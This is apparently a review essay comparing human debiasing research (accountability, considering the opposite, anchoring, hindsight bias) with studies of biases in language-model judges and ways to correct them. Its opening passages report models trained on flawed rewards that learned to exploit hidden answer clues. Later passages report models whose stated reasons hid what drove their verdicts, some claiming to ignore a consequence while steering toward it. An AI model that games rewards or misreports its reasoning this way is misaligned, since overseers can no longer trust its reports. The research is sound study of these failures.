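Training that rewards correct verdicts resembles outcome accountability. Raychev and colleagues trained their thinking story judges this way. But the people in the forecasting tournament knew they would be scored, whereas training adjusts a model's parameters after it gives its verdicts, and the changes remain when nobody is checking. Such training is more like learning from months of feedback than preparing for an interview.

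In both cases, rewarding outcomes depends on someone measuring the outcome correctly. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used deliberately flawed rewards to train small models on mathematics and programming problems. Some training questions contained a hidden clue to the answer, and some automatic graders accepted certain wrong answers. The models learned to exploit these flaws and earned higher rewards than models trained without them. When the researchers removed the clue, the models that had exploited it did badly, though their written reasoning still looked plausible.

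Zhang's team detected these shortcuts by measuring how strongly the model favoured one answer after each step of its reasoning. The model usually settled on an answer early when it had taken a shortcut, whereas its confidence tended to rise gradually when it had worked the problem out. On mathematics problems, this method scored about 0.9 on a measure of detection where 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.6 for GPT-4o, which only read the written reasoning. These models were solving problems, not grading, but a judge trained on labels that happened to favour long answers could presumably learn a shortcut in the same way.

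The alternative is to reward convincing explanations, as the forecasting tournament partly did with its process group. But persuasive writing might easily sway model judges. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested judges that assess answers about images. Ordinary plausible explanations shifted their judgments about as much as deliberate attempts at persuasion, even though the image, question and answer stayed the same. If a judge like this supplied the training reward, a model could earn it by making a wrong verdict sound reasonable.

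Process accountability works best when the audience can check that the stated method produced the judgment. Tapwal and colleagues try to make this possible for a model judge by splitting its work into stages. The judge first writes notes on each summary under fixed criteria, quoting passages from the source. It cannot edit these notes afterwards and must base its scores only on them. The total scores then determine the ranking. Tapwal and colleagues report that this procedure made verdicts and explanations considerably less sensitive to irrelevant labels.

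This seems to contradict the small benefit that Brown's team found from citing evidence, but Brown's judge could cite the evidence and still defer to the expert, whereas Tapwal's had to build its ranking from the notes. Locking the notes would not help if the label had already affected which passages the judge quoted.

### Do the written reasons show what changed the verdict?

Lerner and Tetlock ask whether accountability changes how people think or only what they say. People may tell an audience what it wants to hear while keeping their private opinion. Gupta and colleagues report something closer to the reverse in model judges. The verdicts shifted when the judges were told the consequences, but the written reasoning showed no sign of this. They searched 4,560 of DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought for words related to the consequences and found none.

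That result needs some caution because a keyword search can miss a paraphrase. The list also included everyday words that should turn up by accident in thousands of texts, so a count of exactly zero may mean the search did not work properly. And since the consequences changed only a small share of the verdicts, there was no influence to report in most of the reasoning chains. The researchers conclude that the bias acts before the reasoning begins, but they did not measure anything inside the model that could show this.

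In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), six model judges compared pairs of answers with invented labels, such as a date of 1950 or 2025. When the researchers swapped the dates on pairs of stories, the rate at which Claude 3 Haiku chose the first story changed by 71 percentage points, yet its reasons never mentioned the dates. The prompt asked for the choice before the reason, so the judges were explaining choices they had already made, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did.

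Mentioning the label did not remove its influence either. On factual questions, Gemma and Qwen models mentioned the dates in about half of their explanations, and their choices still moved by 37 and 32 points. A recent date is arguably relevant to a factual answer, so those two judges may have been reporting a real reason. It is harder to see why a recent date should matter for a short story.

A judge's reasons can also vary while its verdict stays the same. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four judges repeatedly check whether workplace documents followed their instructions. The verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time. Shergadwala measured the stability of the reasons by grouping similar justifications and calculating the share in the largest group. That share was above 90% when the judge looked for particular names or phrases, and as low as 19% when it counted words. The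 judges gave different counts on different runs but reached the same verdict each time.

Shergadwala treats the varying counts as invented evidence, which seems right, since a text has only one word count. The variation doesn't show that the verdict was a guess, because a model judge, like a person, can tell that a text is well under a 200-word limit without knowing its exact length. But if another run would have given a different number, the number in the explanation can't have decided the verdict. A change of reasons is less suspicious for tone and style, where stability ranged from 35% to 83%, because a document can have several features that support the same verdict.

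*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test of whether a model will report that a consequence influenced its answer. Models estimated quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. In one version of the prompt, an estimate above a threshold would send money to a good cause, and one below it would send money to a bad cause. The other version swapped the causes. Because the two versions contained nearly the same text, the difference in estimates cannot come merely from adding a passage to the prompt, as it might in Gupta's experiment.

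An unaffected model's estimates would help the good cause half the time. Estimates from the most biased models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so about 90% of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 about 58%. Gemini and one of the Qwen models often wrote that they were trying to help the good cause. Claude models often wrote that they were ignoring the donation, but revised their estimates until the result favoured the good cause. Whether an influence is mentioned in the reasoning therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

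For most of the models, longer reasoning was associated with less bias. But models also tended to keep reasoning when their first estimate fell on the unfavourable side, so the association does not establish that longer reasoning reduces bias.

The team found a similar gap in grading. Two coding agents chose the best of four answers in a file that labelled each answer with the model that had supposedly written it. All four came from the same model, and the researchers shuffled the labels. Both agents preferred answers labelled with more capable models, and neither mentioned this in the text it showed the user. Betley and colleagues did not check the agents' private reasoning in this test. An instruction to load only the data appropriate for a fair assessment removed the bias in one agent but not the other. Both agents lost the bias when told to load only the questions and answers, so that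 they never read the labels.

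## People asked to consider the opposite

Accountability tends to improve a judgment when it makes people think of objections before anyone raises them. Experimenters can also ask people for objections directly, without making them answer to an audience. This technique, called considering the opposite, means deliberately looking for reasons why one's first judgment might be wrong. It has a better record than most ways of giving reasons, though asking for too many contrary reasons can strengthen the bias it is meant to remove.

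### Explaining a claim makes it seem likelier

*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviews experiments in which people became more confident that something was true after explaining why it might be, or simply imagining that it was. More recently, Tešić and Hahn described this as a consistent finding.

Explaining why an event might happen can make it seem more likely, even when the experimenter chooses the event. In a 1977 experiment by Ross and colleagues, people read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained why the patient might later have committed suicide, or contributed to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical but still came to think it more likely.

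*Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) measured the effect with evidence that favoured no conclusion. The 307 students read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, each of whom had given two risky and two cautious answers on a test. Students who explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters then estimated the correlation between riskiness and success at 0.65. Students who explained why risk-takers might make worse ones estimated it at −0.17, and students who explained nothing estimated it at 0.32. The two groups that gave explanations could not both be right. The experimenters had assigned the explanations, so being able to give one was not a sign that it was true, though in other settings it can be.

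Koehler argues that to explain a claim, people temporarily assume it is true and check how well it accounts for the evidence. While they do this, they interpret the evidence in its favour and stop looking for alternatives. A standard rule of probability shows what they leave out. Evidence should multiply the odds of a claim by this ratio:

P(evidence | claim is true) / P(evidence | claim is false)

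Someone explaining why a claim is true thinks only about how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true. If that chance is 60%, the claim seems to fit the evidence well. But if the chance is also 60% when the claim is false, the ratio of the two chances is 1 and the evidence should not change how likely the claim seems. Considering the opposite makes people think about how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false.

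### Why trying to be fair is not enough

In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one apparently showing that the death penalty deters crime and the other that it does not. Both sides found the study that agreed with them more convincing.

Lord, Lepper and Preston tried to correct this bias in *Considering the opposite* (1984). They told some people to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

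Lord, Lepper and Preston's second experiment concerned impressions of someone's personality. Snyder and Swann's *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction* (1978) had found that people who want to know whether a stranger is an extravert mostly plan to ask about extraverted behaviour, such as how the stranger would liven up a party. Almost anyone can sound extraverted when answering such a question. Lord and colleagues again compared an instruction to be fair with an instruction to consider the opposite. In both experiments, they also tested materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable without any explicit instruction. The experiments had 150 participants, according to a library record of their paper.

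Considering the opposite reduced bias more than being told to be fair did, both when people were instructed to consider it and when they only saw the altered materials. Hirt and Markman, describing the same research, report that the fairness instruction did not reduce bias at all. People were probably not just doing what they thought the experimenters wanted, since telling them to be unbiased makes the desired behaviour at least as obvious.

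The likely reason is that people already believed they were being fair. If a bias comes from failing to think of a possibility, wanting to be accurate does not bring that possibility to mind. Asking about the opposite result gives people something specific to do, and it can reveal a double standard they had not noticed.

Motivation does sometimes reduce bias, however. Hirt and Markman cite an experiment by Schuette and Fazio (1995) in which people expected the researchers to compare their judgments with those of experts, and expected to justify them to other participants. These people showed no bias in assessing the evidence. They may have raised objections on their own, as accountable people sometimes do.

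Research on anchoring, the pull of a number someone has just seen, suggests that motivation is enough to reduce bias when people can work out the answer by trying harder. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) describes experiments from 1996 in which neither a prize for the best estimate nor a warning about the anchor reduced its influence. Kruglanski and Freund found less anchoring among people who expected to be evaluated, but Mussweiler and his co-authors point out that their task had an answer people could work out from the given probabilities. Someone who does not know how many African countries belong to the United Nations cannot find out by trying harder.

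### Reasons against one's own answer

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tested whether thinking of reasons against an answer makes people's confidence in it more realistic. Volunteers answered two-option general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They answered ten questions in the ordinary way. Before answering ten others, they wrote down every reason they could find for and against each option and rated the strength of each reason.

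In a second, less demanding experiment, 200 people each answered 30 questions normally. For another 30, they chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each, before stating their confidence.

In the table, overconfidence is average confidence minus the percentage of right answers. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probabilities people gave and how often they were right at each level of confidence. A person who always said they were 90% sure and was right 75% of the time would have an error of 0.15², or 0.0225.

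| Reasons people wrote | Overconfidence, without / with reasons (points) | Calibration error, without / with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both options | 9.1 / 2.8 | 0.022 / 0.005 |
| One reason for the chosen answer | 9.8 / 9.4 | 0.020 / 0.018 |
| One reason against it | 7.4 / 5.2 | 0.015 / 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 / 5.7 | 0.012 / 0.006 |

The full list of reasons reduced the typical gap between confidence and accuracy from about 15 percentage points to about 7. People also answered more questions correctly (66.9% against 62.9%), although that difference could be due to chance. The smaller gap is unlikely to come from practice, because calibration did not improve steadily during the second experiment.

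Writing a single reason in favour of the chosen answer made almost no difference. Koriat and his co-authors think this is because people already have such a reason in mind when they choose. If so, people asked to pick an answer and then justify it mostly write down what they were already thinking.

The evidence that writing a single contrary reason helps is weaker than the paper suggests. Writing one significantly improved calibration, but the drop in overconfidence could have been due to chance. Writing one supporting and one contrary reason reduced calibration error by the same amount as a contrary reason alone (0.006), though only the latter reduction was statistically significant. Koriat and colleagues were puzzled that writing both reasons did not help, but the two instructions may well have worked about equally well.

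People who had to write both a supporting and a contrary reason often used the contrary one just to qualify the supporting one. Those who had to write only a contrary reason found it difficult, and 11 of the 66 mostly wrote supporting reasons instead. Koriat's team left these 11 out of the main analysis, but the improvement in calibration was still significant when they were included.

People may not have weighed the contrary reasons once they had found them. In the first experiment, people were more confident when their reasons for the chosen answer were stronger (a correlation of 0.56), but the strength of their reasons against it was unrelated to their confidence. Koriat and colleagues suggest that looking for contrary reasons makes people less confident in general, while the supporting reasons still determine which answers they feel surest about. A general drop in confidence helps people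 who are overconfident, as most of these volunteers were, but would make a well-calibrated person underconfident.

### Used cars and random numbers

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested the technique outside the laboratory. An experimenter drove a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to garages and dealerships in Germany and asked 60 experienced mechanics and dealers what it was worth. Before they answered, he told some that he thought it should sell for about 2,800 marks and others that he thought it should sell for about 5,000, and asked whether that was too high or too low. He also told half of the experts that a friend had called the figure too low (if it was 2,800) or too high (if it was 5,000), and asked them for reasons the figure might be wrong.

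| Price the experimenter suggested | Average estimate, no arguments | Average estimate, after arguments against the price |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Gap | 1,043 | 347 |

The suggested price strongly influenced experts who had the car in front of them, and arguing against it removed about two-thirds of that influence. But the experts who argued against the price had also heard the friend's opinion. A second opinion that the price is too high is a reason to lower an estimate, even for someone who can't think of any arguments.

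Mussweiler and his co-authors considered a related objection, that the experts might have thought it rude to contradict a customer until he invited criticism. They argue against this partly because experts who gave more arguments against the high price also gave lower estimates. That correlation was modest (−0.39) and came from only 15 people. For the low price, the correlation was slightly negative, though it should have been positive if arguments that the price was too low led to higher estimates.

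Their second study avoids both problems. They asked 31 students to estimate the chances of two political events in Germany, one of them Chancellor Kohl's re-election. Before each estimate, the researchers gave the students a number, either 20% or 80%, told them it was random, and asked whether the chance was above or below it. Some students then listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it would not, and some listed none.

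Arguing that the event would happen raised students' estimates, and arguing that it would not lowered them, but the anchor still had an effect whichever arguments they listed. On average, the anchors moved estimates by about a third of a standard deviation and the arguments by about half of one. Students who argued against their anchor therefore tended to overshoot. Those who saw 80% and argued that the event would not happen gave lower estimates than those who saw 20% and argued that it would.

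Contrary arguments seem to work here by shifting judgment in the opposite direction, and nothing ensures that this shift equals the original bias. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge that considering the opposite can distort an accurate judgment if the person corrects for an influence that does not exist. They also argue that people can use the technique without knowing the direction of a bias. That is doubtful for anchoring, because in the car study the experimenter told the experts which way to argue.

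### What an anchor brings to mind

Mussweiler and Strack call their explanation of anchoring selective accessibility. Suppose someone asks whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks. People test whether it might cost exactly that by looking for facts that fit, such as that a Mercedes costs even more. Those facts come to mind most easily when they then estimate the price, so the estimate ends up too close to 40,000. Looking for contrary reasons brings to mind facts that don't fit, such as the price of a small hatchback.

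This is close to Koehler's account of explanation. In both cases, people briefly treat something as true and collect evidence for it, and the evidence is still on their minds when they judge.

However, *Failures to Replicate a Key Result of the Selective Accessibility Theory of Anchoring* (Harris and colleagues, 2019) reports that one of the theory's main results could not be reproduced. This counts against the theory's explanation of anchoring more than against the use of contrary reasons, which could help even if that explanation is wrong. Mussweiler and colleagues describe a separate experiment in which Chapman and Johnson (1999) found that one reason against an anchor's implications was enough to eliminate its effect on predictions of a presidential election.

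Hirt and Markman's second study also conflicts with the idea that judgments depend on which facts come to mind. They gave 548 students a detailed report on two school football teams that were about to play each other. Students who explained a convincing win by one team came to think that team more likely to win. Some students then explained a second result, which for some of them was another win by the same team, but by a different margin.

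Explaining two wins by the same team removed the bias just as well as explaining one win by each team. Yet students who explained two wins by the same team still recalled relatively more facts that favoured that team. Of the relevant facts they recalled, 69% favoured Medway among students who had explained two Medway wins, compared with 56% among those who had explained two Norwood wins. What these students recalled did not predict their judgments, whereas it did for students who had explained only one result.

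### Other alternatives also work

Hirt and Markman think a second explanation helps because it makes people realise the outcome is hard to predict, so they start considering other possibilities for themselves. If so, the second explanation doesn't have to be of the opposite outcome. The firefighter study supports this, since students who explained both a positive relationship and no relationship gave about the same estimates as students who explained a positive and a negative one. The correlation estimates from all the groups with two explanations were between 0.26 and 0.33, close to the 0.32 from students who had explained nothing.

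In a third study, Hirt and Markman recruited 115 baseball fans in the early summer of 1993 and had most of them explain how the Montreal Expos might win their seven-team division. Some then explained how another team might win. The Florida Marlins were in their first season, so hardly anyone thought they had a chance.

| Teams the fans explained | Estimated chance that the Expos would win | Average predicted finish for the Philadelphia Phillies |
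|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 2.6 |
| Expos | 69% | 3.2 |
| Expos, then St. Louis Cardinals | 45% | 2.0 |
| Expos, then Chicago Cubs | 51% | 2.0 |
| Expos, then a team they chose | 45% | 2.0 |
| Expos, then Marlins | 64% | 3.3 |

Explaining a plausible rival removed the effect of explaining the Expos, but explaining the Marlins did not. The last column supports Hirt and Markman's account of why. Fans who wrote about the Cardinals or the Cubs ranked the Phillies higher, but did not rank the team they wrote about significantly higher. Nobody had asked them to think about the Phillies, who were leading the division at the time and went on to win it.

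People who knew more about the subject were harder to sway. Among fans who explained only an Expos win, those who scored better on a baseball quiz were less inclined to predict one. Explaining a result also had less effect on students who knew more about football. Wilson and colleagues had found something similar when they asked people to analyse their political attitudes.

In these studies, people who gave a second explanation ended up with roughly the same judgments as people who explained nothing, so the second explanation undid the harm done by the first. That is useful to anyone who has to give reasons anyway, but it does not show that considering alternatives improves on an immediate judgment. Koriat's study is better evidence for that, because people who made a full list of reasons were better calibrated than when they just answered.

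### When contrary reasons are hard to find

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found that asking for more contrary reasons can be worse than asking for none. They studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once you know a result, that it was likely all along. Students read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Most were also told who had won, and some of these then listed either two or ten ways the other side could have won.

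The table shows the average probability that students gave to the result they had read about. In the first experiment they rated the other side's chances, so the figures for that experiment are 100% minus those ratings.

| | First experiment (56 students) | Second experiment (79 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Did not learn who won | 45% | 48% |
| Learned who won, listed nothing | not tested | 58% |
| Learned who won, listed two ways | 55% | 54% |
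| Learned who won, listed ten ways | 76% | 68% |

Students who tried to list ten ways the outcome could have been different showed the strongest hindsight bias. Sanna and colleagues attribute this to how difficult the task felt. Students rated its difficulty 6 out of 7, compared with 3 for listing two ways, and they seem to have concluded that if alternatives were so hard to think of, there couldn't be many.

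A simpler explanation would be that the later ideas were worse, since people struggling to reach ten may write down things they find unconvincing. A follow-up, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, makes this less likely. Participants listed 4 or 12 ways in which a football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have turned out differently. Listing 12 increased hindsight bias, but not among people who blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge. If weak ideas had caused the increase, it should have appeared whatever people blamed for the difficulty.

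The benefit of listing just two ways is uncertain. In the second experiment it lowered the estimate from 58% to 54%, a drop that could easily be due to chance in groups of about 20.

Difficulty finding reasons can be informative. The baseball fans presumably struggled to explain a Marlins victory because the Marlins were a bad team, and they were right to stay unconvinced. But a quota makes the search feel like a failure even when there are several good reasons to find. Koriat's volunteers had to list all the reasons they could, with no target number. They wrote about three per question in total, and their calibration improved more than in any other condition.

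### Reasoning alone and in argument

Koriat's volunteers easily found reasons for their own answers and struggled to find reasons against them. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that we should expect this if reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people. Someone who wants to persuade needs reasons for their own side and can leave the objections to the listener, who has to be more critical because they risk being misled. On this view, people who reason alone will be one-sided and easily satisfied with their own reasons, but a discussion between people who disagree and want the right answer can work well.

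Some of the best evidence comes from a logic puzzle called the selection task. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel always has an even number on the back. The answer is the vowel and the odd number, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people instead pick the cards the rule mentions, the vowel and the even number. In an experiment by Moshman and Geil (1998), 9% of individuals found the right answer, compared with 75% of small groups that discussed the puzzle.

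Trouche and colleagues (2016) tested whether people are more critical of other people's arguments than of their own. Participants solved reasoning problems and wrote down their arguments. Later they evaluated one of their own arguments, presented as someone else's. More than half of those who did not notice the trick rejected the argument, and they were more likely to reject it when their original answer had been wrong. People can evidently recognise many bad arguments that they don't question while making them.

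The theory also fits a detail of Koriat's second experiment. People who had to write one reason for their answer and one against it often mentioned the objection in order to limit it, as an advocate would. An instruction to consider the opposite may work because it makes people look for the objections an opponent would have raised.

The psychologist Jonathan Evans objected in a 2011 commentary, *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, that people also reason to imagine possibilities and plan for them, which is useful even with nobody to persuade. Hirt and Markman's baseball fans seem to have done something like this when they reconsidered the Phillies unprompted. Mercier and Sperber could reply that the fans did so only after an experimenter had made them explain a second team's victory. These experiments can't settle what reasoning evolved for, but both sides can accept that people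 who reason alone tend to favour the answer they already have.

It is less clear how far the advantage of discussion extends. The selection task has an answer that one person can prove to the others, so a group needs only one member who sees it. Nobody can prove that one short story is better than another, and a group discussing them might settle on the view most members held at the start. The audience can also influence people's views. In a study by Tetlock and colleagues, students who expected to talk to someone whose politics they knew moved towards that person's views before the conversation began.

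## Contrary reasons and multiple estimates in language models

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether several one-line instructions to doubt a first answer would reduce anchoring in language models. They used 62 questions from a prediction game, each with a fact, usually a useful one, and two numbers that might act as anchors. In one question, the models had to estimate the temperature in Ottawa on a Sunday afternoon. The fact was that it had been 68°F the Sunday before, and the anchors were two other players' guesses, 60°F and 76°F. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o answered each question 30 times with the fact alone, 30 times with one anchor added and 30 times with the other.

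Other players' guesses had a particularly strong effect. On the 12 questions that used them, GPT-4o's answers after the two guesses differed, on average, by 78% of the gap between the guesses. Lou and Sun then tried four remedies: reasoning step by step, stating general principles first, ignoring the guess, and reflecting on a first answer. None helped significantly, and GPT-4o's figure was between 80% and 89% with each remedy. Giving some weight to another player's guess is reasonable, but not after an instruction to ignore it.

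Showing both guesses together worked better. On eight of the 12 questions, one guess raised GPT-4's answer and the other lowered it, and its answer with both was close to its answer with neither. In one case it answered 68 with no guess, 75.7 after the high one, 60.9 after the low one and 68.5 after both. On the other four questions, both guesses moved the answer in the same direction, and showing both did not help. For example, GPT-4 answered 6 with no guess, 9 after one guess, 11.7 after the other and 10 after both.

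Balancing the input in this way differs from asking for contrary reasons. It requires a second number that errs in the opposite direction by a similar amount, which is hard to find without knowing the answer. A model asked for contrary reasons still has only one anchor in its prompt and must produce the opposing reasons itself. Mussweiler and Strack's car experiment combined the two methods by also giving the experts a friend's opinion. None of Lou and Sun's remedies asked why a guess might be too high or too low, so they did not test the technique that helped the car experts.

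### Models that reason at length

Later work found somewhat weaker anchoring in models trained to reason before they answer. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 100 questions. For 60 of them, the model first said whether a quantity was above or below an anchor (for example, "Does Norway have more than 2,500 fjords?") and then estimated the quantity. The other 40 opened with an irrelevant number, such as the result of a slot machine. Huang and colleagues counted a question as anchored if the answers shifted by a large and statistically reliable amount.

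By this measure, anchoring affected 22% of questions for Qwen3-235B and 25% for DeepSeek-R1, the two reasoning models, compared with 27% for GPT-4o and about 60% for the smallest model. The gap between the reasoning models and GPT-4o is only a few questions, and the models differ in many ways besides reasoning. Jhang (2026) reports in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* that Takenami and colleagues (2025) also saw less anchoring in reasoning models, in simulated price negotiations.

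In Huang's experiments, simply giving a model another turn to improve its answer increased anchoring. The share of anchored questions rose from 35% to 38% for a small Llama model and from 40% to 48% for a small Qwen model. Having the model set a standard for its answer before rethinking it lowered the share to 25% for Llama but left it at 41% for Qwen.

### Measuring an anchor's pull

Jhang measures anchoring with a log anchoring index:

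index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

Suppose the true value is 900. Jhang multiplies and divides the true value by 1.5 to set the anchors, which are therefore 1,350 and 600. If a model estimates 1,080 after the high anchor and 720 after the low one, its estimates differ by a factor of 1.5 and the anchors by a factor of 2.25. The index is ln 1.5 / ln 2.25 = 0.5. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates differ by the same factor as the anchors.

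With logarithms, an anchor 1.5 times too high counts as equally far from the truth as one 1.5 times too low, although here the first is 450 away and the second only 300. The index does not measure accuracy, so a model that answered 5,000 after both anchors would score a perfect 0.

### Five estimates instead of one

People can improve an estimate by making a second one later and averaging the two. Jhang tested whether a similar method helps models by asking them for either one estimate or five, each with a weight for how likely it was to be right. The experiments covered anchoring, hindsight bias and three other biases. Jhang published the hypotheses in advance and ran 45 tests on current models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

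Only 11 of the 45 held. At least six of those were about how models behave when they give a single estimate, so they are not evidence for asking for five. Only one effect clearly exceeded the minimum size Jhang had set in advance, and it was a harmful one. After gpt-oss-120b was told that an event had happened, it should have rated the event's likelihood at 100%, but its rating fell short by about ten points more with five estimates than with one. Sonnet 5.5's rating fell short by about four points less with five than with one.

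The tests did not confirm any benefit for anchoring. In exploratory comparisons using anchors described as random, asking for five estimates lowered the anchoring index from 0.95 to 0.34 for Qwen3 8B but raised it from 0.04 to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b. The larger model had almost no bias to begin with, while Qwen3 8B had been almost copying the anchor, and asking it for several numbers presumably made it give others as well.

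A follow-up on four models separated the effect of asking for several estimates from the effect of asking for weights. In one task, the models updated a probability given new evidence. In the other, they combined the success rates of two groups, which the prompt stated either directly or as failure rates. The table shows average errors in percentage points, and the last column shows how far the answers differed between the two wordings.

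| What the model gave | Updating a probability | Combining two groups | Difference between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Arithmetic steps, then one estimate | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Asking for weights raised the three error figures by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 points. Yet when Jhang averaged the estimates from the last row without their weights, the errors changed by less than 0.1 points. Almost all of the increase therefore came from the models writing worse estimates when asked for weights, rather than from how Jhang combined the estimates. Working through the arithmetic was best throughout, as expected for problems with an exact solution.

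When a model gives five estimates in one reply, it generates each one based partly on the earlier ones, so they are not independent. In one of Jhang's examples, a model judged how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher drove a long-haul truck for a living. It gave 2% when asked for a single estimate. When asked for five, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, which look like a spread around one guess and have a weighted average of 1.925%.

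The usual formula for the variance of an average shows how much this matters. If each of *n* estimates has random error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the average has variance

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

Averaging five independent estimates reduces the variance to a fifth of that of a single estimate. If each pair of estimates has a correlation of 0.9, the variance falls only to 92%. Averaging does not reduce an error that every estimate shares, such as a bias toward the same anchor.

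Separate replies can be nearly as dependent. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had model judges vote several times on the same pairs of answers. The errors in repeated votes from Qwen3 judges correlated at 0.94 to 0.97. The smallest judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. Five independent votes at that single-vote accuracy would have been right only about 43% of the time, so the judge's votes were mostly repeats of one another.

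### Judges that question their own verdicts

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the method for model judges that comes closest to considering the opposite. The judge gives a verdict, writes a critique of whether a named bias influenced the verdict, and then decides again. They tested three models on seven biases, with 500 items for each. The critique improved 20 of the 21 results, and the largest gain was 15 points, for a Gemma model that had favoured long answers.

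Warning the judge before it saw the answers worked better than the critique against one bias, a preference for answers with invented citations. Claude Opus 4.6 got 106 of these 500 items wrong. The critique corrected 28 and the warning corrected 62. In its critiques, the judge often identified a citation as false but still described its verdict as unbiased. Pradhan and Goley's models similarly identified impossible statistics but relied on them anyway. The early warning's advantage resembles a result from Tetlock's murder case, where accountability helped only people who knew about it before they read the evidence.

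In the citation test, though, the answer with citations was always the wrong one. A judge that had only learned to distrust citations would do well on this test but badly when the better answer cited its sources. The tests for confident wording and elaborate formatting have the same flaw, so none of the three can show whether a judge has overcorrected.

People judge their own arguments more leniently than other people's. Yin's controls rule out this weakness in Claude's self-criticism, because Claude did about equally well when the prompt attributed the first verdict to a different model. Naming the bias mattered somewhat more than who gave the first verdict. Averaged over the seven tests, Claude scored 91.2% with no critique, 93.0% when it looked for any systematic bias, and 94.4% when the prompt named the bias.

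The reported controls do not include an equally long second look without any mention of bias, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the criticism and how much from further reasoning. Ordinary reasoning can produce gains of this size. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which the worse answer is superficially appealing. Asking for step-by-step analysis raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 74% to 87% but made little or no difference to the two Gemini models.

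Asking a judge whether a bias influenced its verdict also differs from having it argue for the other answer. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that makes a model judge give the best case for the answer it is about to reject and compares this with neutral reasoning of the same length. Whether considering the opposite works on model judges is therefore still unknown.

### Giving each side an advocate

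Several designs assign the contrary case to a separate model. In *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (2024), advocates argue for each of two answers, and a panel of jurors with different personas decides. *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026) describes an advocate that may mention only an essay's strengths and a skeptic that may mention only its weaknesses. The survey *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) recommends devil's advocates to produce real disagreement. These designs resemble showing a model both anchors, since the judge sees a case for each side.

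In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving two copies of a model opposed roles brings their scores closer to human ones. One copy was told to be strict and the other lenient. Both scored a text from 1 to 5, read each other's scores and reasons, and revised their own over four rounds. The final score was the average of the two. Six models graded 600 Korean essays and 700 summaries this way. In another condition, both copies had the same neutral instructions. This is a good control for the extra reasoning because it has the same number of rounds.

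| | Average essay score (human average 3.49) | Error on essays | Rank correlation with humans on essays | Error on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 3.35 | 0.644 | 0.504 | 0.682 |
| Strict judge alone | 2.73 | 0.973 | 0.499 | 0.884 |
| Debate, same instructions | 3.25 | 0.733 | 0.451 | 0.687 |
| Debate, strict against lenient | 2.90 | 0.935 | 0.424 | 0.813 |

The strict copy largely won the debate with the lenient one. A strict judge working alone gave every essay lower marks but ranked the essays almost as well as a neutral judge, so harshness alone would be easy to correct. The debate between strict and lenient copies also made the ranking worse. In this experiment, even a debate between neutral copies did not beat a single judge.

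The harm is not explained by the copies anchoring on each other's scores. When Song and colleagues hid the scores and let the copies exchange only reasons, the error on essays rose further, from 0.935 to 1.040.

Objections can also make verdicts less stable. In *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a critic reads a judge's verdict, and its prompt encourages it to reach a different one. The judge then keeps or revises its verdict. Before the debate, one judge's verdicts stayed the same 77% of the time when the order of the answers changed. After one round, this fell to 70% with a copy of itself as the critic, 62% with GPT-4o-mini and 59% with DeepSeek-V3. Two more rounds recovered little of the loss.

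Ma and colleagues conclude from lower consistency that debate amplifies bias, but it can also mean that a judge has become more erratic. This judge's consistency fell on all four biases they tested, whichever of the four critics it was paired with. That looks more like a general loss of stability than four biases growing at once. Ma and colleagues found more resistance to bias when one model read several independent verdicts and then gave its own.
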